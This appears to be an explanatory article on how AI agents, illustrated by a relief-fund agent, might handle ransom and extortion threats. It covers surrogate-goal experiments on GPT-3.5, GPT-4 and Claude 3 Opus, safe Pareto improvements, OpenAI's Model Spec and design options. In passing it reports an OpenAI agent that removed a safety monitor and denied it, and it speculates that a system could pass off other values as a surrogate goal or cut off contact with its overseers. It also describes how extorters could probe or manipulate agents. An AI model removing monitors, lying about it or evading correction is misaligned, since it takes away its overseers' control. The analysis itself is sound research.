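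The researchers suspect that models learned this from human writing, in which people rarely make pointless threats. If a character threatens to bake nine very salty loaves unless someone pays $100, the reader assumes the victim has some reason to fear this. A relief agent that reasoned the same way would be easy to exploit, because an extorter could threaten it with almost anything.

The researchers therefore added the instructions described earlier, which told the models to give in to highly effective threats and ignore silly ones.

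#### The four methods

- **A simple prompt** explained surrogate goals and told the model to treat burning money like a real attack of the same cost.
- **Fine-tuning**, or further training on examples, taught the model to answer threats to burn money as it would answer real threats.
- **Three separate prompts** divided the work. The model decided whether the text contained a threat to burn money, rewrote any such threat as a real one, and then answered the rewritten version.
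- **Three prompts with fine-tuned translation** used the same steps, with extra training for the rewriting.

Each of the three prompts began a new conversation, so the prompt that had the model decide whether to give in contained only the rewritten threat. If that prompt had also included the original threat to burn money, the model might have refused because nobody would be hurt.

#### How the researchers measured success

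Let p be the probability that the original model gives in to the real threat, and p′ the probability that the altered model gives in to the threat to burn money. The researchers estimated the average of (p′ − p)² across the scenarios, which is zero if the surrogate goal works perfectly.

Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a probability. If a model had a 50% chance of giving in to each threat, the squared difference between two sets of 20 answers would still average 0.025, as if there were a real gap of about 16 percentage points. The researchers subtracted an estimate of this noise, so some of their results are slightly below zero.

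An average error of 0.001 could come from a gap of about 3 points in every scenario, or from a gap of about 32 points in one scenario and none in 100 others. The second case would matter in practice because an extorter can look for the one scenario in which the agent behaves differently.

#### Results and side effects

Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, with the three prompts close behind and the simple prompt much worse. The simple prompt also altered the answers to real threats, which the other two methods left almost unchanged. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, and tested it on 32 scenarios not used in training. With the three prompts, GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that it gave usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The comparison between fine-tuning and the three prompts therefore depends partly on which models were used with each.

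A surrogate goal should not make the agent oppose burning money in general, for instance by campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes. The researchers checked this with 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat.

| Method | Approximate change in behaviour when there was no threat |
|---|---|
| Three prompts | At most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |
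| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | Just over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | About 9 points |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | More than 10 points |

The simple prompt also lowered some models' scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Claude 3 Opus did much worse, apparently because it refused more questions, while GPT-4's scores did not fall. The other methods had little or no effect on these tests. The researchers preferred the three prompts overall because a model that detects no threat to burn money answers the original question.

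GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were all at least two years old when the paper appeared, and much better models existed. A newer model might follow the simple prompt more accurately, but it might also be more likely to notice that a threat to burn money would hurt nobody.

The experiment tested whether a model could treat two kinds of threat alike, but not whether an extorter would choose the harmless one. The researchers suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat, which would come closer to testing this.

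### Whether a kidnapper would switch

The experiment instructed the model to work only for its user and disregard everyone else's interests. In one example in the prompt, a kidnapper demands $50,000 from a parent, and the child's safety matters because the parent cares about it. A relief agent would need that kind of concern for a villager its operators had never met.

A surrogate goal could do the most good before anyone takes a hostage. A criminal who wants money from the fund and believes that it has the surrogate goal can threaten to burn money instead of capturing anyone. If the agent refuses his demand, he burns some money, but no aid worker has spent months in captivity.

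Someone who already holds a hostage has less reason to switch to threatening to burn money. He has already carried out the kidnapping, and he would still have to decide what to do with her. He could release her first, but he would then be giving up a threat that he knows people take seriously for one that he may not trust to work.

The hostage also lets him pressure others besides the fund, such as her family, employer and government. Baumann discusses a similar case, in which an agent and its relatives all want it to stay alive but each has adopted a different surrogate goal. A threat to one surrogate goal affects only whoever adopted it, so an extorter may prefer to threaten the agent's life, which affects them all. To avoid this, the agent and its relatives would need to coordinate their surrogate goals, but each might be tempted to choose one that attracted fewer threats.

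Oesterheld and colleagues describe a related problem that arises with three agents. A real threat by one agent against another may draw in the third, while a simple surrogate threat may not. A kidnapping brings in the police, but burning one's own banknotes probably does not. It is then unclear which harmless threat would be equivalent to the real one, or how the threatened agent should respond to it.

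A surrogate goal also cannot redirect someone who wants to hurt the victim for reasons other than extortion. A group that kills hostages for publicity or revenge would get neither from burning money. This is a serious limitation for the fund, because the hostage-takers most likely to kill may also be the least likely to threaten money instead.

The extorter also has to know about the surrogate goal and believe that the agent has it. A gunman who stops a car on a remote road has probably never heard of it, but someone who can run the fund's model could test for the goal with invented threats. Baumann points out that an agent with a surrogate goal has a reason to keep it secret, since anyone who learns of it can use it for extortion. Announcing the goal is therefore easier before the agent adopts it. If extorters don't believe the announcement, they go on threatening people, and the agent responds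 as it did before.

The developer could make the agent less likely to give in to real threats, so that a threatener would do better by threatening to burn money. But the agent would then also be more likely to refuse a kidnapper who didn't know about the surrogate goal, which would put his hostage in more danger.

### The temptation to stop paying

When the fund pays someone not to burn money, it gives up food and medicine to prevent something that would hurt nobody. Paying causes a harm of 1 and refusing causes none, so the developer has a reason to make the agent refuse. If the agent refuses, extorters lose whatever they burn and go back to taking hostages. Extorters who foresee this never switch from taking hostages to threatening to burn money.

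The proof that safe Pareto improvements leave nobody worse off assumes that everyone bargains as if the harmless alternative did not exist. Critics' main objection is that people may instead choose tougher agents once they know that a failed negotiation will do them little harm. This can happen without anyone intending it. If developers keep whichever models get the best results, models that refuse demands will gradually replace those that give in.

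One answer is to leave the decision entirely to an agent that really has the surrogate goal. Two companies could do something similar by sending lawyers to negotiate and paying them according to the results of the altered game. The lawyers would have no reason to refuse more often, even if they knew the companies' real losses were small. But each company could still hire a more aggressive lawyer than usual, just as a developer could choose a tougher model before adding the surrogate goal.

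DiGiovanni describes two conditions that might reassure the other side. Under participation independence, an agent demands the same amount whether or not the other side joins the arrangement. Under foreknowledge independence, it demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the other side would not join. Suppose an agent demands 60 percent of some resource from everyone, but would have demanded only 50 percent if it had known the other side would stay out. It meets participation independence but not foreknowledge independence, because the prospect of a less damaging conflict led it to demand more. Researchers have not settled which condition an agent needs to meet.

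A post summarised on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists two obstacles besides higher demands. An agent might turn down a helpful arrangement to look aggressive, hoping for a better offer. The two sides might also insist on different arrangements, which would bring back the bargaining problem they were trying to avoid.

Even a successful arrangement protects only the parties who take part in it. Two companies might use one to avoid a price war that would have benefited their customers. In a kidnapping, the hostage usually benefits too, but the people who needed the food and medicine can lose out if the fund starts paying more often.

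### Current research

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study a method they call renegotiation. Each side submits a program that bargains for it. If the programs would clash, they replace that outcome with one that is better for both sides.

Their version leaves neither side worse off than if it had given in completely. In the earlier example, one agent demanded 6.67 of the 10 units and the other demanded 5, so both got nothing. Under this arrangement, they would get at least 5 and 3.33 respectively, the amounts each would have left after meeting the other's demand in full. Together they would lose at most 1.67 units instead of all 10.

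Under certain conditions, each agent has its own reason to accept such an arrangement. DiGiovanni lists some of these conditions that still need work. The existing results assume that the agents commit independently, that they don't expect others to punish them for taking part, and that each can verify how the other's program would have responded to different programs. A kidnapper and a relief fund would have trouble meeting the last condition, because the kidnapper can't publish his decision process the way the fund can publish its model.

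The research agenda, which the Center published in April 2026, has three parts:

- tests of whether current AI models recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements later;
- research on when agents would agree to them, together with a case to AI companies for keeping the option open;
- preparation for using AI systems to do more of this research.

DiGiovanni expects, but is not certain, that advanced AI systems will use safe Pareto improvements even without this work. One worry is that a developer might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult any humans. It calls the risk minimal, but a system seeking different values for other reasons could try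 to present them as a surrogate goal, or cut off contact with the people who would have objected. A developer could avoid that risk by choosing the surrogate goal before releasing the system.

DiGiovanni notes that surrogate goals arguably succeed only if the agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already has the surrogate goal would see burned money as a real loss, so it has no reason to become more stubborn because the threats are harmless to everyone else. If the developer sets the refusal policy afterwards, knowing that nobody will be hurt, kidnappers have good reason to suspect that the policy is tougher than it would otherwise have been, and to keep taking hostages.

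## Published rules for AI behaviour and the design choices they leave open

A developer who wants an agent to refuse ransom demands, or to have a surrogate goal, has to write the policy down and train a model to follow it. OpenAI publishes much of what it wants from its models in a document called the Model Spec. The first version came out in May 2024 and the eighth in October 2026.

These texts show what OpenAI intends, which may differ from what its models do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of the models. A model can also learn the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in an unfamiliar situation. A real ransom demand could easily be such a situation. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) mentions an OpenAI agent that removed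 a safety monitor and then denied it.

### What OpenAI asked of its models in October 2025

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Root-level rules bind the model whatever anyone tells it. OpenAI's other instructions rank next, followed by those of developers who build products on the model, and then those of users. Text from elsewhere, such as a web page or an incoming email, has no authority unless one of these parties grants it some.

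If the relief fund used this model, its operators would be the people building the product, and the agent would treat the kidnapper's email as information, not as an instruction. An email that merely ordered the agent to send all the fund's money abroad should therefore have no effect. But a ransom note works without any authority, because an agent instructed to minimise deaths pays when it learns from the note that a hostage is in danger.

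One root-level rule tells the model to "proactively try to prevent imminent real-world harm" when it notices a dangerous situation. OpenAI's examples show how little this permits:

- If a user on a video call is working under scaffolding that looks ready to fall, the model should tell him.
- If a user smells gas, it should suggest leaving the area and contacting the gas company.
- If a user is frightened by a stranger outside her home at night, it should advise her to call the emergency services. OpenAI classes a reply in which the model contacts the police itself as overstepping.

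The rule requires a model to warn and advise. A model that saw a hostage on video would urge the user to call the police, but the rule would give it no reason to send anyone money.

Under OpenAI's rules, a model may pursue only the goals its instructions entail. It must not try to preserve itself, accumulate resources or act as an enforcer of law or morality, which rules out whistleblowing and vigilantism. It should never act directly to benefit humanity unless someone explicitly tells it to. OpenAI explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. If models chose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be judging morality for everyone who used them.

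Most of the firm limits are prohibitions. For example, the model must not help anyone build weapons of mass destruction or commit terrorism, and must avoid causing direct physical harm to people. These limits are meant to hold even if an extorter raises the stakes. OpenAI says the model must not change how it interprets a higher-level rule because of an argument such as "if you don't do this, 1000s of people will die". If two root-level rules conflict, the model should do nothing. A kidnapper who ordered it to cut off a patient's oxygen would therefore gain nothing by taking more hostages.

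Whether paying a ransom breaks one of these limits depends on who receives it. Paying a terrorist group arguably helps terrorism. The model should also comply with applicable law, so it should not pay ransomware attackers on behalf of a North Carolina state agency. But paying an ordinary criminal gang breaks no obvious root-level rule, which leaves the decision to the fund.

### Harm prevention as a goal or as a limit

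An instruction to minimise deaths gives an agent a goal, while a rule against causing deaths only limits what the agent itself may do. A kidnapper who threatens to kill a hostage therefore has much more leverage over an agent that follows the instruction. OpenAI's rule on imminent harm creates only a small duty to help, because its examples and the ban on overstepping narrow wording that could otherwise be read as a goal.

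| What the kidnapper demands | Agent with the goal of minimising deaths | Agent that must not cause harm | Agent following OpenAI's 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ransom of 1 for one hostage | Pays | Has no reason to pay | Pays only if its instructions call for it |
| The death of a patient, for twenty hostages | Kills the patient | Refuses | Refuses |

(The agent in the first column ignores the later effects of giving in.)

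A kidnapper has the most leverage over an agent whose goal is to prevent harm, because he can demand anything less harmful than what he threatens. He has the least leverage over an agent that is only forbidden to cause harm itself, but if that agent has no other concern for people, it would also let a river flood an aid worker's house.

He can also try to use the limit against the agent. Suppose he connects a bomb to the fund's payment system, so that the next payment for food will set it off. The agent would then cause a death by doing its ordinary work, and a rule against causing harm would require it to stop. If he wanted to end the food deliveries, he has succeeded. The agent could answer, as Gewirth would, that the bomber is responsible, but then it would have to make the payment and set off the bomb.

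The table also doesn't show how easily an operator can add a goal that the developer left out. OpenAI was careful not to give its model a goal like minimising deaths, but its rules allowed the fund's operators to tell their agent to do exactly that. The kidnapper can then exploit this goal.

The remaining consideration is the agent's scope of autonomy, an agreement about what it may do, how much it may spend and when it must stop and ask. In OpenAI's example, an agent booking a business trip to London confirms a budget of $4,000 before it starts. The agent must stay within the agreed scope even when exceeding it seems to be in the user's interest. If the fund's operators had never mentioned ransoms, the agent should therefore ask them before paying one, but it could pay if they had authorised it to spend up to 4 on anything that saves lives.

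### What changed in October 2026

The latest revision organises the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it does so because models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 compared the new text with the previous version, from August 2026, and found that a section headed "Minimize harm" had replaced one headed "Stay in bounds" (*OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定*, 2026).

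Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises minimising harm as respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Both parts concern the model's own conduct. This content is more cautious than the headings, which alone suggest that OpenAI has turned a limit into a goal close to the instruction that made the relief agent easy to extort. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, also reads the five values as rules of action, in contrast to Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue.

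The phrase about foreseeable consequences does not settle whether an agent should pay a ransom. If refusing and paying both count as actions, the foreseeable consequences include the hostage's possible death in the first case and another kidnapping in the second. An agent applying the phrase would have to compare these harms, which requires estimating how many kidnappings each payment causes.

The revision also changes who can authorise harmful side effects. OpenAI moved the rule about limiting them from the root level to the user level, where an explicit instruction can override it. According to 日本時事新聞, the model now needs explicit and specific permission before it harms other people more than social norms allow. Paying a ransom that will finance another kidnapping could require such permission. The kidnapper would then have to frighten someone who can give it, and the fund's staff may be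 easier to frighten than its agent. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports that Anthropic's model Opus described it as making no practical difference, given what users could already do.

A new root-level rule requires the model to support human oversight. The model must let authorised people monitor, correct, replace or stop it, and treat its own judgement as fallible even when it is confident. The AI in Miller and colleagues' story, which gave itself an enormous dislike of yielding to blackmail, would break this rule if it then resisted correction. An agent that follows the rule can make only commitments that its legitimate overseers can undo. If the fund wants a binding promise to refuse, it has to bind its own staff too, for example by requiring its whole board to approve any ransom.

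OpenAI has kept the instruction to treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a simulation or a test. This helps researchers learn how a model would respond to an actual kidnapping. It also helps kidnappers, because if the model behaves consistently, they can rehearse the threat to find out whether the model would give in.

Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A threat to a third party is a difficult case because faithfulness to the operators, concern for the hostage and concern for later victims can each favour a different response.

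### Five designs for the relief fund

Suppose the kidnapper again spends 0.2 on seizing an aid worker and demands 1. The table shows the average result of one kidnapping under four designs. The fifth choice, whether to publish the policy, mostly affects the number of kidnappings.

| Design | Kidnapper's average gain | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| The agent answers only for its own conduct | −0.2 | 5 |
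| It refuses but helps in other ways, lowering the chance of a killing from 50 to 40 percent | −0.2 | 4 |
| Humans decide, and pay half the time | 0.3 | 3.5 |
| It can give at most 0.2, and the kidnapper accepts | 0 | 1.2 |
| It can give at most 0.2, and the kidnapper does not accept | −0.2 | 5 |

#### A duty confined to the agent's own conduct

An agent may be forbidden to hurt anyone but have no duty to stop other people from doing so. A kidnapper who threatens to kill a hostage gets nothing from such an agent, because if he carries out the threat, the agent has done nothing wrong by its own standard.

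An agent with no duty to prevent harm fails mainly when nobody is making a threat, because it would decline to pay for medical treatment or flood barriers. A few such cases a year could cancel the benefit of refusing ransoms. The operators would therefore have to tell it to help people in danger, and whether a kidnapper could exploit that instruction would depend on its wording.

Designers could list the dangers the agent should deal with, such as disease, hunger and floods, and leave out harm that someone threatens to get something. This works as long as the agent can identify such threats. But it also leaves the agent indifferent to a hostage, so it might not even pass on a message that could help the police find her.

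#### Refusing the demand and helping in every other way

Here the agent refuses to pay but does everything else it can for the hostage. It tells the fund's security staff, checks where she was last seen, stays in contact with the kidnapper and warns her colleagues to stay off the road. The kidnapper gets no money and runs a greater risk of capture.

The help makes refusing less dangerous. If it lowers the chance of a killing from 50 to 40 percent, the break-even ratio falls from 2.5 to 2. At 30 percent the ratio would be 1.5, below the increase in kidnappings that Brandt and colleagues estimated for countries that make concessions.

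A kidnapper can respond by threatening to kill the hostage if anyone calls the police. An agent that obeys makes a concession that may be worth more to him than the ransom. An agent that calls them anyway may endanger the hostage, as the deaths of French hostages in rescue attempts show. Software is poorly placed to make this decision alone, especially when the family, the employer and the local police disagree about what is safe.

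The agent may not have the authority to call the police. The 2025 text treats doing so on a user's behalf as overstepping, so the fund would have to arrange in advance whom the agent may contact. A list of people inside the organisation is the safest start. If the agent sent the police to any address in an alarming email, hoaxers could use it to send armed officers to a stranger's home. They could then cause harm through the agent's help without holding a hostage.

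Talking to the kidnapper is also risky. Arin and colleagues found that willingness to negotiate was about as closely linked to later hostage-taking as success was. The agent can reduce this risk by discussing the hostage's health and release, but never what the kidnapper would get in return.

#### Handing the decision to humans

If an agent passes every threat to a manager, a kidnapper can still get whatever the manager concedes. But a kidnapper who tests threats on the model beforehand learns only that it will forward his message, which is an advantage over an agent that reveals the point at which it gives in. If the manager refuses, the hostage suffers as she would if anyone else had refused.

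The manager may be easier to extort than the agent. She may know the hostage, and the kidnapper can threaten her children. The fund can make extortion harder by giving the decision to several people and hiding their names.

The number of threats is another problem. Emailing a threat takes little effort, so suppose the fund receives 50 a week and only one is real. If a manager needs 20 minutes to check each, she spends almost 17 hours a week on them. She may start approving whatever the agent recommends, and then the agent is in effect making the decision again. OpenAI similarly warns that too many requests for confirmation can make users approve them automatically.

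The agent also needs a rule for when nobody at the fund answers before the kidnapper's deadline. Paying by default would encourage kidnappers to write at night and set short deadlines, but if the agent refuses, a real hostage may die because a manager was asleep. OpenAI's scope of autonomy favours refusal, since an agent that reaches its own time limit must stop until someone confirms a new scope. The fund could reduce the danger by keeping a trained negotiator on call and having the agent ask the kidnapper for more time.

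#### Capping what the agent can give

With a limit of 0.2, as with the insurers' low ransoms, the kidnapper can at best recover his costs. If he rejects the offer, the hostage faces the same danger as after a refusal.

Whether the cap works depends on what it applies to. If it applies to each payment, the kidnapper can demand 0.2 five times and collect the full ransom. If it applies to a month, someone with a weak threat can use it up, leaving nothing for a hostage taken a week later. If the agent can pass work to ten other agents with a cap of 0.2 each, the real limit is 2. The 2025 text requires these helpers to work under the same scope as the original agent, and Mowshowitz notes that the 2026 version forbids getting round a restriction by delegation or indirect action. A shared account that holds only 0.2 would be more reliable than either rule.

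A kidnapper can also ask for things other than money, such as the route of the next convoy, a witness's home address or a password to the fund's files. Sending these costs the fund nothing, so a spending limit won't block them. The limit has to cover information and access as well.

A payment cap low enough to deter a kidnapper also blocks a payment of 1 to a doctor for treating a sick aid worker. To avoid this, the fund can allow larger payments to approved hospitals and suppliers. A kidnapper would then have to get an accomplice onto the approved list or pass the money through someone already on it, which is harder than giving the agent an account number.

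#### Publishing the policy or keeping it secret

A refusal can deter only kidnappers who know about it. A fund that refused in secret would still face 20 kidnappings a year, as it did when it paid, and the annual harm would rise from 40 to 100. Almost all of the harm from the policy would fall on the hostages, and nobody would benefit.

If an agent publishes the most it would pay in ransom, kidnappers will ask for nearly that much. Publishing exceptions to a refusal to pay also helps kidnappers, because a policy of never paying except for children gives them a reason to take children.

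An operator could put the policy in the agent's confidential instructions. Under the 2025 text, the model should refuse to reveal such instructions or confirm that they exist, and should lie about them only as a last resort. But secrecy protects the policy only weakly if a kidnapper can discover it by testing threats on the model beforehand.

A published refusal fails if the model doesn't follow it. OpenAI says that a public text helps people tell whether a behaviour is intended or a mistake, and it has released a set of tests that compare its models with the Spec. The fund could likewise publish the results of tests that vary the wording, deadline and language of the threats. If those tests found that the model paid 2 percent of the time, publishing the figure might attract anyone who can send many emails, so the fund would do better to fix the model first.

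Staff also have a claim to know the policy, because they can't accept a risk that their employer hides from them.

### Messages that only look like threats

All of these designs except a general cap require the agent to recognise extortion, and many other messages resemble it. An informant may write that bandits will attack the convoy on Thursday unless it takes another road. A mother may write that her daughter will die by Friday unless the fund sends medicine today. Each message describes a death that the fund can prevent by spending money. Such messages often include a deadline, and they may be impolite because the writer is frightened.

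A filter for threats will also catch some honest requests. Suppose that each year the agent refuses to pay ten real kidnappers and turns away ten honest people by mistake. Each refusal adds 3 to the harm, and each kidnapping the policy prevents saves 2. The policy would have to prevent 15 kidnappings a year to make up for the refused ransoms alone, and 30 to make up for the mistakes as well. If the agent instead sent doubtful cases to a person who paid the honest ones a day later, and each delay added 0.5 to the harm, the policy would have to prevent 17.5.

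The agent can often avoid judging the sender's motives by setting aside any harm the sender says he will cause and asking whether there is still a reason to act. The daughter's illness is still a reason to send medicine. The bandits are still a reason to act, provided that the informant isn't working with them. The ransom note gives no other reason to pay, although the hostage still needs help.

The agent can also offer help in a form that is useless to an extorter. The mother will usually be glad if a local clinic treats her daughter and bills the fund. The informant has no reason to object if the convoy takes the other road and he gets the same small fee as any other informant. If someone insists on cash to a private account and threatens to make things worse if he gets anything else, that is better evidence of extortion than the wording of his first message. It is not proof, because a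 desperate person may live where no clinic will come, so the agent should pass such a case to a human rather than close it.

#### When a user threatens to hurt himself

A user may tell the agent that he will kill himself unless it sends him money. This has the form of a threat, but it is not a third-party threat because the person in danger is the one making it. He may be suicidal, trying to get money, or both. An agent that treated him as an extorter and ended the conversation to discourage similar threats could contribute to his death.

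OpenAI's 2025 text has a root-level rule against encouraging or enabling self-harm. Under this rule, the model should respond supportively whenever the context suggests a credible risk, even if the user never mentions suicide. In one example, a user who has lost his job and can't pay his rent asks where to buy rope, and the model should respond to the danger instead of answering the question about shops. If the danger is immediate, the model should always advise the person to get help at once. Under separate guidance on mental health, the model should never change the subject or quit the conversation.

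None of this requires the agent to send the money. It can tell the user plainly that it can't, that it takes what he said seriously, and that it wants him to contact a crisis line or someone nearby now. If he repeats the demand, the agent should refuse again and show the same concern. It should not make its support depend on his withdrawing the threat, or accuse him of manipulation, since the accusation may be wrong and wouldn't help even if it were true.

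An agent need not refuse a demand for something it would do anyway. If a user says he will hurt himself unless the agent keeps talking to him, it should keep talking, as it would have without the threat. If a man who qualifies for the fund's emergency grants threatens suicide in his application, he should get help for the danger he is in and the grant on the usual terms, because refusing him over the threat would punish him for being desperate.

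#### Refusing a ransom without ignoring the hostage

The same separation works for the kidnapping, where the agent can treat the danger to the hostage and the demand for money as two different matters and respond to both.

1. It forwards the original message to the fund's security staff at once, marked as a possible kidnapping, and leaves them to decide about the police.
2. It checks whether the aid worker is missing, using her schedule, her last known position and a call to her phone. If she answers, the threat was probably false.
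3. It warns other staff in the area and holds back any convoy due to use the same road.
4. It tells the sender that it cannot pay, that no further message will change this, and that a named office will speak to him about her safety. It asks for proof that she is alive and passes on any medical needs she has.
5. It keeps the fund's other work going, so that a false threat cannot stop the food deliveries.
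6. It records the demand once, and treats later messages about the same hostage as part of the same case, so that repeating the demand gains the kidnapper nothing.

Only the fourth step depends on the message being a threat. If the sender turns out to be a frightened relative passing on someone else's demand, the agent will already have started looking for the aid worker, and the relative will have the number of someone who can help.
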